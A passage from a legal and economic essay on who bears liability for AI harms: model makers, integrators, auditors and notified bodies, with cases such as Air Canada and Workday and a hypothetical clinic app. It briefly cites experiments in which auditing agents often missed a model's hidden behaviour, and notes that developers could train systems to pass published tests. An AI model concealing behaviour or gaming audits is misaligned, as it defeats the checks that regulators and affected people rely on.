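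The annex requires the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. It also requires information on the training, testing and validation data, including their type, their origin and how the maker selected them. An engineer could use this information to connect the model to an app, but not to judge how often the app will be wrong.

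| What an integrator needs | Annex XII, for general-purpose models | Article 25, for a firm that takes over a finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, input limits | Yes | Yes, as part of the documentation |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes, in outline | As far as needed to assess compliance |
| Results of the maker's own tests | No | As far as needed to assess compliance |
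| Known failure modes | Not listed, though Article 53 requires an understanding of limitations | Yes |
| Access for testing | No | Yes, targeted |
| Warning before an update | No | Not expressly |

The gap on test results looks deliberate, because Article 53 does require the maker to document its evaluations for the authorities. The duty to keep the documentation up to date does not fill the gap on updates, since a maker could replace the model days before revising the documentation. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice go a little further by promising to answer integrators' requests for additional necessary information, normally within 14 days.

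### Open-weight models

An integrator can avoid unannounced updates by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It then has white-box access, can run any tests it likes and can keep the same version for years. But it loses almost everyone who might have shared the cost of a liability claim.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds such software into a commercial product, the victim can sue the integrator but not the software's developer. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Many of the best-known open-weight models come from large companies that give them away and earn money from related services. The preamble does not settle whether that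 is a commercial activity, and an integrator counting on recourse should assume that the company will deny that it is.

Makers of open-source models also need not supply the Annex XII documentation if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage, unless the model poses systemic risks. Article 25 is stricter in one respect, because it exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A firm in Munich that downloads a model from a public website would therefore need a written agreement with a company that may not know the firm exists. The model comes with a written licence, but this usually doesn't commit the company to helping the firm.

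An integrator that alters a model heavily may also become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Few integrators will come near this threshold, since ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Under product liability law, though, even a modification that takes little computing power can make the integrator the manufacturer of the modified model if it changes the risk.

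### Component suppliers in American law

American law also holds the maker of the finished product liable for its parts, but it is more protective of suppliers. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the seller of a component is liable only if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the seller substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective.

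Vitek, a Texas company, made jaw implants containing Teflon, which broke down under the pressure of chewing and damaged the surrounding bone. Vitek, the integrator in this case, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had sold it the Teflon. Federal courts ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe in its many other uses, DuPont had not designed the implants, and it had warned Vitek that it made no medical grade. A maker of general-purpose models would like judges to treat its product the same way.

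The rule on participation gives suppliers a reason to avoid involvement in integrators' products. A model maker that helps an integrator adapt its model to medicine may share liability for the result, while one that sells access without asking how the model will be used probably will not. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Google as well as the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app that she blamed for her son's suicide. She alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google had done so.

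### Harm that product liability leaves out

Wachter, a law scholar at Oxford, objects in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the European rules concentrate on material harm and neglect bias and financial loss. A Canadian and an American case suggest how an integrator can still be liable for those harms on other grounds.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. When Moffatt sued for the difference, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*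 (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called that "a remarkable submission" and awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of its website against another.

The decision binds no other court and concerns a small sum, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company that uses software to answer customers in its name is as responsible for those answers as it would be for a printed leaflet. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need to know who had built it. If an outside supplier had built it, the airline would have had to rely on its contract with that supplier to recover the money.

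*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the seller of hiring software rather than the company using it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American discrimination statutes bind employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found no support for treating Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated the task of rejecting and advancing applicants to it. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet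 to remove everyone over forty, where the spreadsheet's seller takes no part in the decision.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) proposes deciding whether a software supplier is an employer's agent by how much weight the software's output carries. If recruiters almost never override its recommendations, the supplier is an agent even though a human formally decides. But an agent acts under its principal's control, and employers cannot see how the software ranks people. Chang answers that employers keep the right to control it, because they can switch features off, override results, audit the outputs or cancel the contract. This is persuasive, since someone who hires a lawyer also controls the lawyer without being able to check the legal reasoning. Chang excludes publishers of open-weight models because no employer has delegated anything to them. The same logic would probably exempt the maker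 of a general-purpose model that had no dealings with the employers, leaving the integrator to face the applicants' claims.

Chang also finds it significant that Judge Lin, California's 2025 employment regulations and the plaintiffs' latest complaint all describe agency in similar terms. The regulations support Chang's argument, but the complaint does not, because the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote it to match the judge's ruling.

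In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) preliminarily approved a nationwide group action over age discrimination, covering applicants aged forty and over since September 2020. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in that period. In January 2026, HR Dive reported, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. In June, Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history, the defect in the Munich example.

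The latest stage began on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for further nationwide classes and asked the judge to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says that the three disputed features came from two companies, that each employer enables and configures them, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of those who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. If accurate, this comparison weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

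### A silent update in a clinic

Suppose a firm in Leipzig sells an app to forty clinics in 2029. Patients describe their symptoms, and the app sorts them by whether they need a doctor now, today or this week. The firm built the app on a hosted language model, for which it pays the model maker €90,000 a year. Before launch, the firm tested the app on past cases of serious illness, and in 1% of them it wrongly advised waiting.

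One spring the model maker replaces the model with a cheaper one under the same name and tells nobody. A new version can be less accurate at some tasks. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June versions. In Leipzig the app's error rate on urgent cases rises to 4%. A doctor notices six weeks later, after 5,000 seriously ill patients have used the app. It told 200 of them to wait, and the old version would have told about 50. Most see a doctor in time anyway, but eight suffer lasting injury, with an average loss of €200,000.

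About 150 of the 200 errors would not have happened without the update, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's injury is around 75%. The normal German standard of proof requires near certainty, so all eight patients might lose on causation. Under the directive, the court need only find the link likely if it accepts that proof is excessively difficult, perhaps because nobody can run the old model any more. All eight can then win, in which case the Leipzig firm owes €1.6 million.

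The firm then tries to recover its loss from the model maker. If a court held the model maker nine-tenths responsible for replacing the model without notice, then without any contract terms the firm could recover €1.44 million and would bear €160,000 itself. But the contract caps the model maker's liability at one year's fees, so the firm recovers €90,000 and bears €1.51 million.

The directive does not prevent this. Its ban on contractual limits protects only injured people, and it leaves recourse between companies to national law. It expressly addresses one contract term, which protects small suppliers. An integrator has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the integrator agreed to waive its claim. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover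 or assets, counting the companies it is linked to. The exception is meant to let small software firms innovate, and it has little effect on victims because the integrator is liable to them anyway. If the integrator is insolvent, the victim can still sue the small supplier for the full amount.

A large model maker cannot use this exception. The Leipzig firm could argue that an express permission for small suppliers implies that large ones may not limit recourse, but the reference to national law makes that argument weak. The firm would have a better argument if German law governed the contract, though model makers usually choose a different law. German courts review standard terms even between businesses, and they often strike down caps on liability for breaching a contract's essential duties when the cap is well below the foreseeable damage.

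The firm could have prevented most of the loss without anyone's help. It could have run 200 known urgent cases through the app every night and raised an alarm at six or more errors. At the old error rate, this test would have raised a false alarm about once every two months. At the new rate, it would have had an 81% chance of raising the alarm on the first night and a 97% chance within two nights. Two days of the faulty update would have caused about 7 extra errors instead of 150. The firm could also have bought access to a fixed, dated version of the model, if the model maker offered one.

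### What integrators can bargain for

Chang expects contracts to divide the risk sensibly between software vendors and their customers, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, with more than ten thousand customers. If integrators could get indemnities and information from model makers, it would matter little whom the law made liable first.

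The published evidence suggests that most integrators cannot recover their full losses from the model maker. TermScout, a contract analysis company, found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability while only 38% capped the customer's, according to figures published by Stanford's CodeX centre in 2025. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, but indemnities were among the exceptions. OpenAI indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, and customers indemnified OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built. On such terms, the Leipzig firm would have been no better off if the patients had sued the model maker instead, because the model maker would have paid them in full and could then have recovered the whole amount from the firm.

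These figures come from standard terms, and large customers negotiate their own contracts, which they seldom publish. Bargaining power clearly helps customers get information. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies that had invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic received sensitive technical information and some consultation rights. A firm that pays €90,000 a year has no such bargaining power, and its supplier would be reckless to accept unlimited liability for medical decisions in return for that fee.

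Article 25 gives the firm slightly more bargaining power, because a model maker that supplies a high-risk system has to agree on information and access in writing. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, but they are voluntary, and the provision does not cover indemnities. A small integrator can refuse a supplier that will not give notice of updates, but it will rarely get one to agree to share damages, so it has to price that risk into its product.

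## When liability makes a certifier more careful: the theory

The Leipzig firm could have prevented most of its loss with a nightly test of its own app, so the prospect of paying €1.6 million gives it a good reason to run one. A certifier can only examine a product and approve or refuse it. Holding a certifier liable therefore improves safety only if the threat makes it examine products more carefully, the closer examination reveals faults, and a refusal keeps the faulty product off the market.

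### Kraakman's conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman named this strategy gatekeeper liability, which he defined in *Gatekeepers* (1986) as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He thought it likely to succeed only when four conditions hold: the misconduct is serious and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it; the gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it; they can and will stop it, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else the wrongdoer could turn to; and legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

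Penalties already give some AI providers strong reasons to be careful. A developer with billions in revenue can pay damages, and regulators can easily find it. Penalties deter less when a provider has few assets, because nobody can collect more than a company owns, or when its faults seldom come to light, and both were true of PIP. Partnoy's 2001 article on the securities markets, *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, gives the same two reasons why companies that sell shares may find fraud worthwhile.

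Kraakman wrote about misconduct, but a provider often does not know about the fault in its own system. The American company in the Munich example never chose to penalise gaps in a CV. Penalties may push such a company to test more, but they cannot deter it from something it does not know it is doing. In such cases the provider has no reason to hide anything, which gives an outside examiner one advantage over TÜV Rheinland's auditors.

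Intermediaries differ in how far they can stop a faulty system. A notified body can block a face-recognition system, unless the provider applies harmonised standards in full and so needs no certificate. A representative can resign, but the provider can then look for another. A private auditor usually blocks nothing, because the provider does not have to hire one. Langenbucher points out that an optional gatekeeper loses the leverage of withholding cooperation. An integrator fully controls its own product, but other firms can still use the model it rejects.

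Detection at reasonable cost is the hardest condition to meet for AI. Testing a hiring system with paired CVs can quickly expose a penalty for employment gaps, but in the AuditBench experiments an agent with the best tool still missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. A representative that only checks whether a file exists will detect almost nothing, however heavy its liability.

Even where liability looks promising, lawmakers must still weigh its cost. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) argues that making gatekeepers liable is justified only if, added to the liability of the company and its managers, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. He thinks the conditions for this are numerous and hard to establish, perhaps impossible to establish to a sceptical policymaker's satisfaction.

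### Reputation as the alternative

Certifiers may have reasons to be careful even without liability, mainly their reputation. A certifier works for many clients, and its approval is worth paying for only while people trust it. Issuing a false certificate earns it one fee but puts all its future fees at risk. The case for making certifiers liable therefore depends on reputation not always being enough.

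Suppose that each careless audit carries a 3% chance of a public scandal. A large firm that would lose €30 million of future profit in a scandal has an expected loss of €900,000 from each careless audit, so it has a strong reason to be careful. The three-person firm that tested the American tool may expect only €300,000 of future profit, so its expected loss is €9,000. If careful work would cost it €10,000 more, it does better financially by being careless.

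Partnoy describes reputation as an asset that a rational certifier will sacrifice when the gain exceeds the loss, and he objects to the assumption that firms will always protect it. He also finds it odd that scholars trust certifiers' reputations after concluding that the reputations of the companies being certified are not enough. A certifier, like a company it certifies, may have a large client today and an uncertain future. The certifier's employees may care even less about the future than the firm does, because their bonuses depend on this year's fees.

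For reputation to make a certifier careful, somebody must also notice its mistakes. Buyers of securities can seldom tell afterwards whether a certifier misjudged the securities or the market fell. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool knows even less, because she sees neither the ranking nor the other candidates. If faults stay hidden, a careless auditor keeps its good name and pays no damages, so neither reputation nor liability makes it more careful.

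The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion matters to the certifier. The public would like a strict certifier, but the provider chooses and pays for one, and may prefer one known for being accommodating. Partnoy describes lawyers who could earn up to a million dollars for a letter approving a doubtful tax scheme. A former US tax official told a reporter that buyers at such prices were paying for "your good name", not for advice.

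Partnoy adds that some certifiers prosper because the law requires their certificate, a privilege he calls a regulatory licence. This describes notified bodies well, because a provider that needs a certificate to enter the market will buy one from any designated body, even if nobody respects its work.

Reputation will probably influence some AI auditors more than others. Langenbucher notes that new specialist firms have no reputation to lose yet, so some may work hard to build one while others may find it more profitable to issue favourable reports. Established audit firms have a name to protect, but they also sell consulting to the companies they audit. A regulator cannot assume that either group will protect the public unprompted.

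### Competition with courtesy certificates

If reputation does not keep certifiers careful, competition can make the problem worse. Winau and colleagues show this with a simple economic model. A notified body receives a fee, c, whatever the outcome. It can pay to examine the product properly, or skip the examination and issue a "courtesy certificate" at no cost. Some bodies are careful because they take their duty seriously, but neither providers nor users can tell which.

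Certification bodies compete on price, so the fee falls towards the cost of the work. A careless body has lower costs and can always undercut a careful one. The careful bodies lose their clients and leave the market, and users can no longer learn anything from the certificate.

Damages and fines change the calculation, because a careless body now has an expected penalty for each certificate:

expected penalty = (1 − α) × (h + s) × ϑ

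Here α is the share of providers whose products comply anyway, so 1 − α is the chance that an unexamined product is faulty. The damages that victims claim are h, the fine is s, and ϑ (theta) is the chance that someone exposes the false certificate. Winau and colleagues assume for simplicity that the body then always has to pay both the damages and the fine. If the fee c is lower than the expected penalty, a careless body loses money on every certificate and only careful bodies remain.

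Suppose a certifier charges €200,000 per certificate, 80% of products comply, and a certifier caught issuing a false certificate faces €10 million in damages and fines. If a false certificate has a 5% chance of being exposed, a careless certifier's expected penalty is 0.2 × €10 million × 0.05, or €100,000 per certificate, so it still keeps half its fee. If the chance is 15%, the expected penalty is €300,000, and the careless certifier loses €100,000 per certificate on average.

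The two outcomes differ only in how often faults come to light, which depends on the product. A visitor wrongly held by stadium guards knows at once that something went wrong, while a rejected job applicant may never suspect it. Winau and colleagues conclude that damages claims work better when users can observe the fault, because each user has an interest in reporting it. They find that fines work better when users cannot observe it, partly because the money can help fund the authorities that look for faults.

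Competition can also help careful bodies once the penalty is high enough. Suppose a proper examination costs €150,000. At a fee of €200,000, a careless body starts to lose money when the chance of exposure passes 10%. But a careful rival can lower its fee to €150,000, and a careless body would lose money at that fee once the chance of exposure passes 7.5%. Above that level, price competition drives out careless bodies rather than careful ones.

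### When a careful examination can miss the fault

In this model, a certifier that examines a product never pays a penalty, so Winau and colleagues assume that a careful examination always finds the fault. That may be nearly true for a lift cable, but it is a poor assumption for AI, and their result changes without it.

Let d be the chance that a careful examination finds a fault that is there. If the body finds the fault, it refuses the certificate and owes nothing. At the higher chance of exposure, 15%, a careless body expects to pay €300,000 under strict liability. A careful body still misses some faults and approves those products, so it expects to pay €300,000 × (1 − d). Care therefore reduces its expected liability by €300,000 × d.

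Suppose that under negligence the victim must prove both that the body was careless and that a careful examination would have found the fault. A careful body then pays nothing, and a careless one pays only for the faults a careful examination would have found, which comes to €300,000 × d. The saving from care is the same.

| Expected payment per certificate | d = 0.1 | d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, careless body | €300,000 | €300,000 |
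| Strict liability, careful body | €270,000 | €90,000 |
| Negligence, careless body | €30,000 | €210,000 |
| Negligence, careful body | €0 | €0 |
| Saving from care, under either rule | €30,000 | €210,000 |

A proper examination that costs €150,000 pays for itself only when d is above one half. At d = 0.7, either rule makes a self-interested body careful. At d = 0.1, neither does, and the body will pay the occasional claim and go on issuing courtesy certificates. Moving from negligence to strict liability raises the damages but gives the body no more reason to take care, because it owes the extra money whether or not it was careful.

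An examination can be worth its cost to society even when the certifier loses money on it. Suppose one system in five is faulty and each faulty system does €10 million of harm. An examination that costs €150,000 and finds one fault in ten then prevents an average of €200,000 of harm (0.2 × 0.1 × €10 million). The certifier saves only €30,000 in damages, because 85% of the faults never come to light. A court could in theory make up for this by multiplying the damages, but it would have to award about €67 million per exposed fault, which few certifiers could pay. Exposing more faults would have the same effect without bankrupting certifiers.

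An authority, however, can fine a body for breaking the prescribed procedure without proving that the omission let a fault through. Suppose it checks one assessment in ten and fines a body €1.5 million for skipping the examination. The expected fine is €150,000, enough to make the examination worthwhile for the body however little it finds. But the fine gives the body no reason to do the examination well. If d were 0.01, the examination would prevent only €20,000 of harm on average, and the fine would still give the body a reason to carry it out.

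### Strict liability, negligence and the wish to know

The two liability rules reward care equally only while d is fixed, and a certifier can often change d by hiring better staff, developing new tests or insisting on seeing the training data. Suppose d is 0.1 with documents alone and 0.7 with proper access.

Under strict liability, the certifier would pay up to €60,000 for access. Without access, its cheapest option is to skip the examination and expect €300,000 in claims. With access, it would spend €150,000 on the examination and expect €90,000 in claims, a total of €240,000.

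Negligence liability, by contrast, gives the body good reason not to ask for access. Without access, it can skip the examination and expect to pay only €30,000, because victims can seldom show that a careful examination would have helped. With access, its cheapest option is to carry out the examination for €150,000. Going without access therefore saves it €120,000 per certificate.

Courts can remove that advantage by asking what access a careful certifier would have demanded, and judging causation by what the certifier would have found with that access. A body that never asked for access would then face €210,000 in expected claims, more than the €150,000 it would cost to ask and do the work. This is another reason to read Annex VII by the standard of a competent body, and to count it against an auditor that it accepted a job without the access the job required.

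Another advantage of strict liability is that, where standards are missing, a court does not have to decide what a careful AI audit looks like, which is difficult when professionals disagree. The court must still decide whether the product was faulty, though, and that is easier when a system misses a tumour than when somebody calls its ranking unfair. Strict liability would therefore suit certificates about physical safety better than certificates about fairness.

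Some scholars would rather require gatekeepers to report suspected wrongdoing than hold them liable for it. Tuch discusses one such proposal, by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on anti-money-laundering rules. A gatekeeper would have to report its suspicions to the regulator, and would be immune from later claims if it did so in good faith. Because the duty would require only suspicion, not knowledge, a gatekeeper would find it harder to avoid by keeping its "head in the sand".

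Tuch favours the proposal but shows that the immunity is hard to design. If it is narrow, a firm that reports a suspicion has documented a warning sign, and a court may then expect it to investigate more thoroughly. If it is broad, the firm can report early and then stop looking. The AI Act already requires representatives to report providers they have reason to think are breaking the law, but it offers them no immunity, so a cautious representative has some reason to avoid learning anything it would have to report.

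Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to share what they know, since each may see too little alone to suspect anything. In the Munich example, the audit firm has its test results, the German software firm has its logs, and the representative has the file describing what data the company used. An auditor who saw all three might have thought to test how the system handled gaps in a CV. Sharing this information would require the provider's consent or a law that overrides its confidentiality clauses.

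### Strict liability with a ceiling

The strongest support for strict liability comes from writers who would limit the amount. Partnoy proposes that gatekeepers, even careful ones, be liable for a percentage of whatever the company pays its defrauded investors. Each gatekeeper would choose and publish its percentage, say 10%, above a legal minimum. He suggests a minimum of 1% to 5%, or the amount of the gatekeeper's fee. This would avoid litigation over how carefully the gatekeeper had worked, which he considers the great expense of the present system.

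The law professor John Coffee prefers a cap tied to income. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes his plan, under which a gatekeeper would pay at most some multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client. Coffee doubts that gatekeepers would compete to offer high percentages, because there were only four big audit firms and a client's managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake. He also fears that large claims would bankrupt a firm the market needs.

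Partnoy replies that a liability ceiling based on revenue bears no relation to the harm, so a gatekeeper would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The ceiling also makes it harder to set a fee for a risky client, because a higher fee raises the ceiling along with the income. The mismatch between ceiling and harm is worse for software, since an auditor's fee barely changes when a tool goes from ten customers to ten thousand.

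Neither plan gives AI certifiers much reason to be careful at the levels its author suggests. In the example above, liability of ten times the €200,000 fee is €2 million, which cuts a careless certifier's expected payment from €300,000 to €60,000. Even an examination that never misses would then save the certifier less than the €150,000 it costs. With liability of 5% of the €10 million damage, the expected payment is only €15,000. At d = 0.7, an examination is worth its cost only if the certifier stands to lose at least about €7.1 million, or 71% of the damage.

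The best defence of the idea is that a limited claim can be worth more than an unlimited one if victims win it more often. Suppose that ϑ includes failed lawsuits, and that victims collect in 5% of cases if they must prove carelessness and in 15% if they need not. At d = 0.7, unlimited liability for negligence then rewards care by €70,000. Strict liability for 80% of the damage rewards it by €168,000, which covers the cost of the examination. So a ceiling need not ruin the incentive, provided it is high.

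Publishing the percentage of liability an audit firm accepts might also inform buyers, because a firm that accepted 50% would reveal more about its confidence than a badge does. But a vendor that wants an easy certificate would look for a firm that accepts only the legal minimum, and the applicants its tool rejects have no say in that choice.

Partnoy's 2001 version has a further flaw for this purpose, because it sets the gatekeeper's share as a percentage of the cash the company itself pays. If the company is bankrupt and pays nothing, the gatekeeper owes nothing either, even though this is when victims most need it to pay. A workable version for AI would have to apply the percentage to the victims' proven losses.

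### Honest clients priced out

Assaf Hamdani, another law professor, identified a cost that any strict rule imposes on people who have done nothing wrong. In Langenbucher's account of his 2003 article, a gatekeeper that cannot tell honest clients from fraudulent ones has to charge them all a fee that reflects the average risk, so the honest clients pay for the fraudulent ones. Some honest clients may then leave the market while the fraudulent ones stay, the whole market may collapse, or little may change.

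Suppose a body certifies ten providers, two of them with faulty systems, and cannot tell which two. Under strict liability it expects to pay 2 × €10 million × 15%, or €3 million, so it must charge each client €300,000. If four of the eight honest providers expect to earn less than that from their systems, they withdraw. The body must then divide the same €3 million among six clients, at €500,000 each, and more of the honest providers leave. The two careless providers can afford the rising fee longest because they saved money on safety work.

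Winau and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result for a market with a single certifier. A high fee can drive out careless providers, since honest ones are willing to pay more. The results differ because of d, the chance that a careful examination finds a fault. In their model, an honest provider is sure of its certificate, while a provider with a faulty product gets one only if its certifying body is careless. If 60% of bodies are careful and never miss a fault, a faulty product has a 40% chance of being certified, so the certificate is worth much less to the careless provider. If careful bodies find only one fault in ten, that chance is 94%, and the fee no longer separates the two.

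Hamdani's argument is therefore strongest where examinations are weak. Negligence raises fees less in those cases. At d = 0.1, a body would add only €30,000 to each fee under negligence, although it would not examine anything under that rule either. The argument applies especially to voluntary audits, because a provider that finds the fee too high can sell its hiring tool without an audit instead of leaving the market.

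A certifier can usually tell its clients apart to some extent, however. Partnoy observes that accountants who cannot prove fraud can still notice signs of it and charge more. Ernst & Young received warnings about false profits at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, nearly a year before the fraud became public, which would have been reason enough to raise its fee. Honest AI providers can also identify themselves by offering their logs, training data and a test copy of their system in return for a lower fee, and a certifier can reasonably charge more to those that refuse. Strict liability then gives honest providers a reason to disclose this information, which helps to solve the problem it created.

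### Transparency and governance instead

Langenbucher thinks that strict liability does not suit AI gatekeepers. She argues that the usual objections apply with greater force because the rules are vague and still changing, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and insurance expensive. The expectation gap is also likely to widen. Because the gatekeeper has limited access to the data and the model, it is not the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Gatekeepers worried about liability may also recommend more compliance work than is useful.

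She would instead make auditors publish their methods and hold AI gatekeepers to the kind of independence and accreditation rules that notified bodies follow. She also wants clients to have something like an audit committee, a group of independent directors to whom an auditor can complain about management. In one count she cites of company disclosures, 40% of companies had given a board committee responsibility for AI in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier.

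Legislators have tended to agree with her. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States set up a supervisor for auditors, put audit committees in charge of hiring them and barred them from selling various consulting services to audit clients. After the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the cap on auditors' liability to their clients and removed it for gross negligence. Neither country gave investors a strict liability claim against the auditor.

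She treats limited access as a reason not to impose liability. The strongest reply is that a gatekeeper's access depends partly on what it asks for, and liability affects how hard it asks. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a similar effect in American regulation, where firms with a legal duty to police other businesses must write a right to inspect them into their contracts. The effect would be weaker for auditors, because they depend on their clients' money, while those firms are often customers who can take their money elsewhere. It would be stronger if every auditor faced the same liability, because a provider could not then find a rival auditor willing to sign without inspecting.

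Her objections also bear mainly on strict liability. Under negligence, a careful gatekeeper with poor access pays nothing for faults it could not have found, and it does not insure the public against everything a certificate seems to cover. Vague rules remain a problem for courts, but published methods would help, because a judge could compare what an auditor did with what its competitors say they do. Shapira and Eckstein argue that authorities should go easier on companies that relied on outside compliance experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least transparency.

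Governance rules have a mixed record. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated and had legal powers of inspection throughout PIP's fraud. Publishing test methods also has drawbacks. Langenbucher concedes that it would turn an auditor's know-how into common property and might fix standards too early, but she accepts both drawbacks. Developers could also train their systems to pass the published tests, unless auditors kept the specific inputs secret.

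Her case is strongest where examinations find little. At d = 0.1, strict liability raises every client's fee by €300,000 without producing any more examinations, while negligence changes neither fees nor examinations. An auditor in that position needs better methods more than a stronger motive, and a small firm cannot develop them alone. Requiring auditors to disclose how they test and what they are later found to have missed would let each firm learn from the others' failures.

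## What happened when certifiers' liability or pay was changed

In the economic models, the threat of damages makes a certifier careful only if a proper examination would have found the fault and somebody later exposes the false certificate. Lawmakers and judges have changed certifiers' liability several times since the 1990s, and a team of economists has experimented with who pays them. No comparable study of AI certifiers seems to exist, so the evidence comes from credit ratings, company accounts, factory pollution and medical devices.

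### Rating agencies refuse consent

A company that wants to sell securities to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an expert whose opinion appears in that document if the opinion is materially wrong, unless the expert proves that it investigated reasonably. Auditors have long faced this liability, but an SEC rule exempted rating agencies. After the financial crisis, in which many mortgage products with top ratings defaulted, section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption, effective 22 July 2010.

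Section 11 covers only experts who consent to the company's use of their opinion, and the rating agencies refused to consent. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reports that Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from offering documents. The refusal stopped new public sales of securities backed by pools of loans. If a sale depended on a rating, SEC rules required the issuer to disclose it, and Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) explains that the issuer could not do so without the agency's consent. Ford's finance company reportedly had to pull a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans.

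The SEC's staff backed down on the day the change took effect. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, announced that issuers could leave ratings out of these filings for six months, and Ford went ahead with its sale. In November the agencies were still refusing, and the staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). According to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*, the head of the industry's trade association said the whole public market would have closed in late January without the extension.

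Cross had presented the relief as a transition, but it was still in place in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals, in a letter published by Americans for Financial Reform (2022), asked the SEC to reverse it. A decade earlier, the Massachusetts Attorney General had complained that the SEC was undermining a duty of competence that Congress had meant to create.

The SEC never restored the exemption, but it stopped requiring issuers to disclose the ratings, so the agencies' consent was no longer needed. The agencies kept rating securities and publishing the results, and investors kept using them. Refusing legal responsibility cost the agencies almost nothing because issuers still paid for the ratings.

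An AI auditor that no law requires anyone to hire could do the same by selling a vendor its report but forbidding the vendor to cite it in any document that would make the auditor liable. A notified body could not do this, because a provider needs a certificate it can use. If the body finds the liability too heavy, it has to stop certifying and lose the fee. Providers that need a certificate would then be stuck, as Ford was, and the authorities would face the same pressure to relax the rule.

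Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, described this kind of reaction three years before the agencies refused. He argued that threats of liability make professionals resist useful work. Auditors had long refused to commit to detecting fraud, and gatekeepers fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable for failing at it.

### Accurate ratings or cautious ones

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, Section 933, was harder to avoid because it applied at once, whether or not a rating agency consented to anything. Agencies had usually defeated investors' lawsuits by arguing that a rating is an opinion protected as free speech, so that the investor had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the facts. Section 933 lets an investor's claim go forward if the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. It also makes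 it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested whether the new threat of liability made agencies more accurate or only more cautious. Agencies have a reason to be cautious because investors sue over ratings that turn out too high but almost never over ratings that turn out too low. The researchers compared 18,606 rating announcements from before the Act (January 2006 to July 2010) with 8,019 from after it (to May 2012), all on the bonds of American companies outside the financial industry. They allowed for each company's size, debts, earnings and share price swings.

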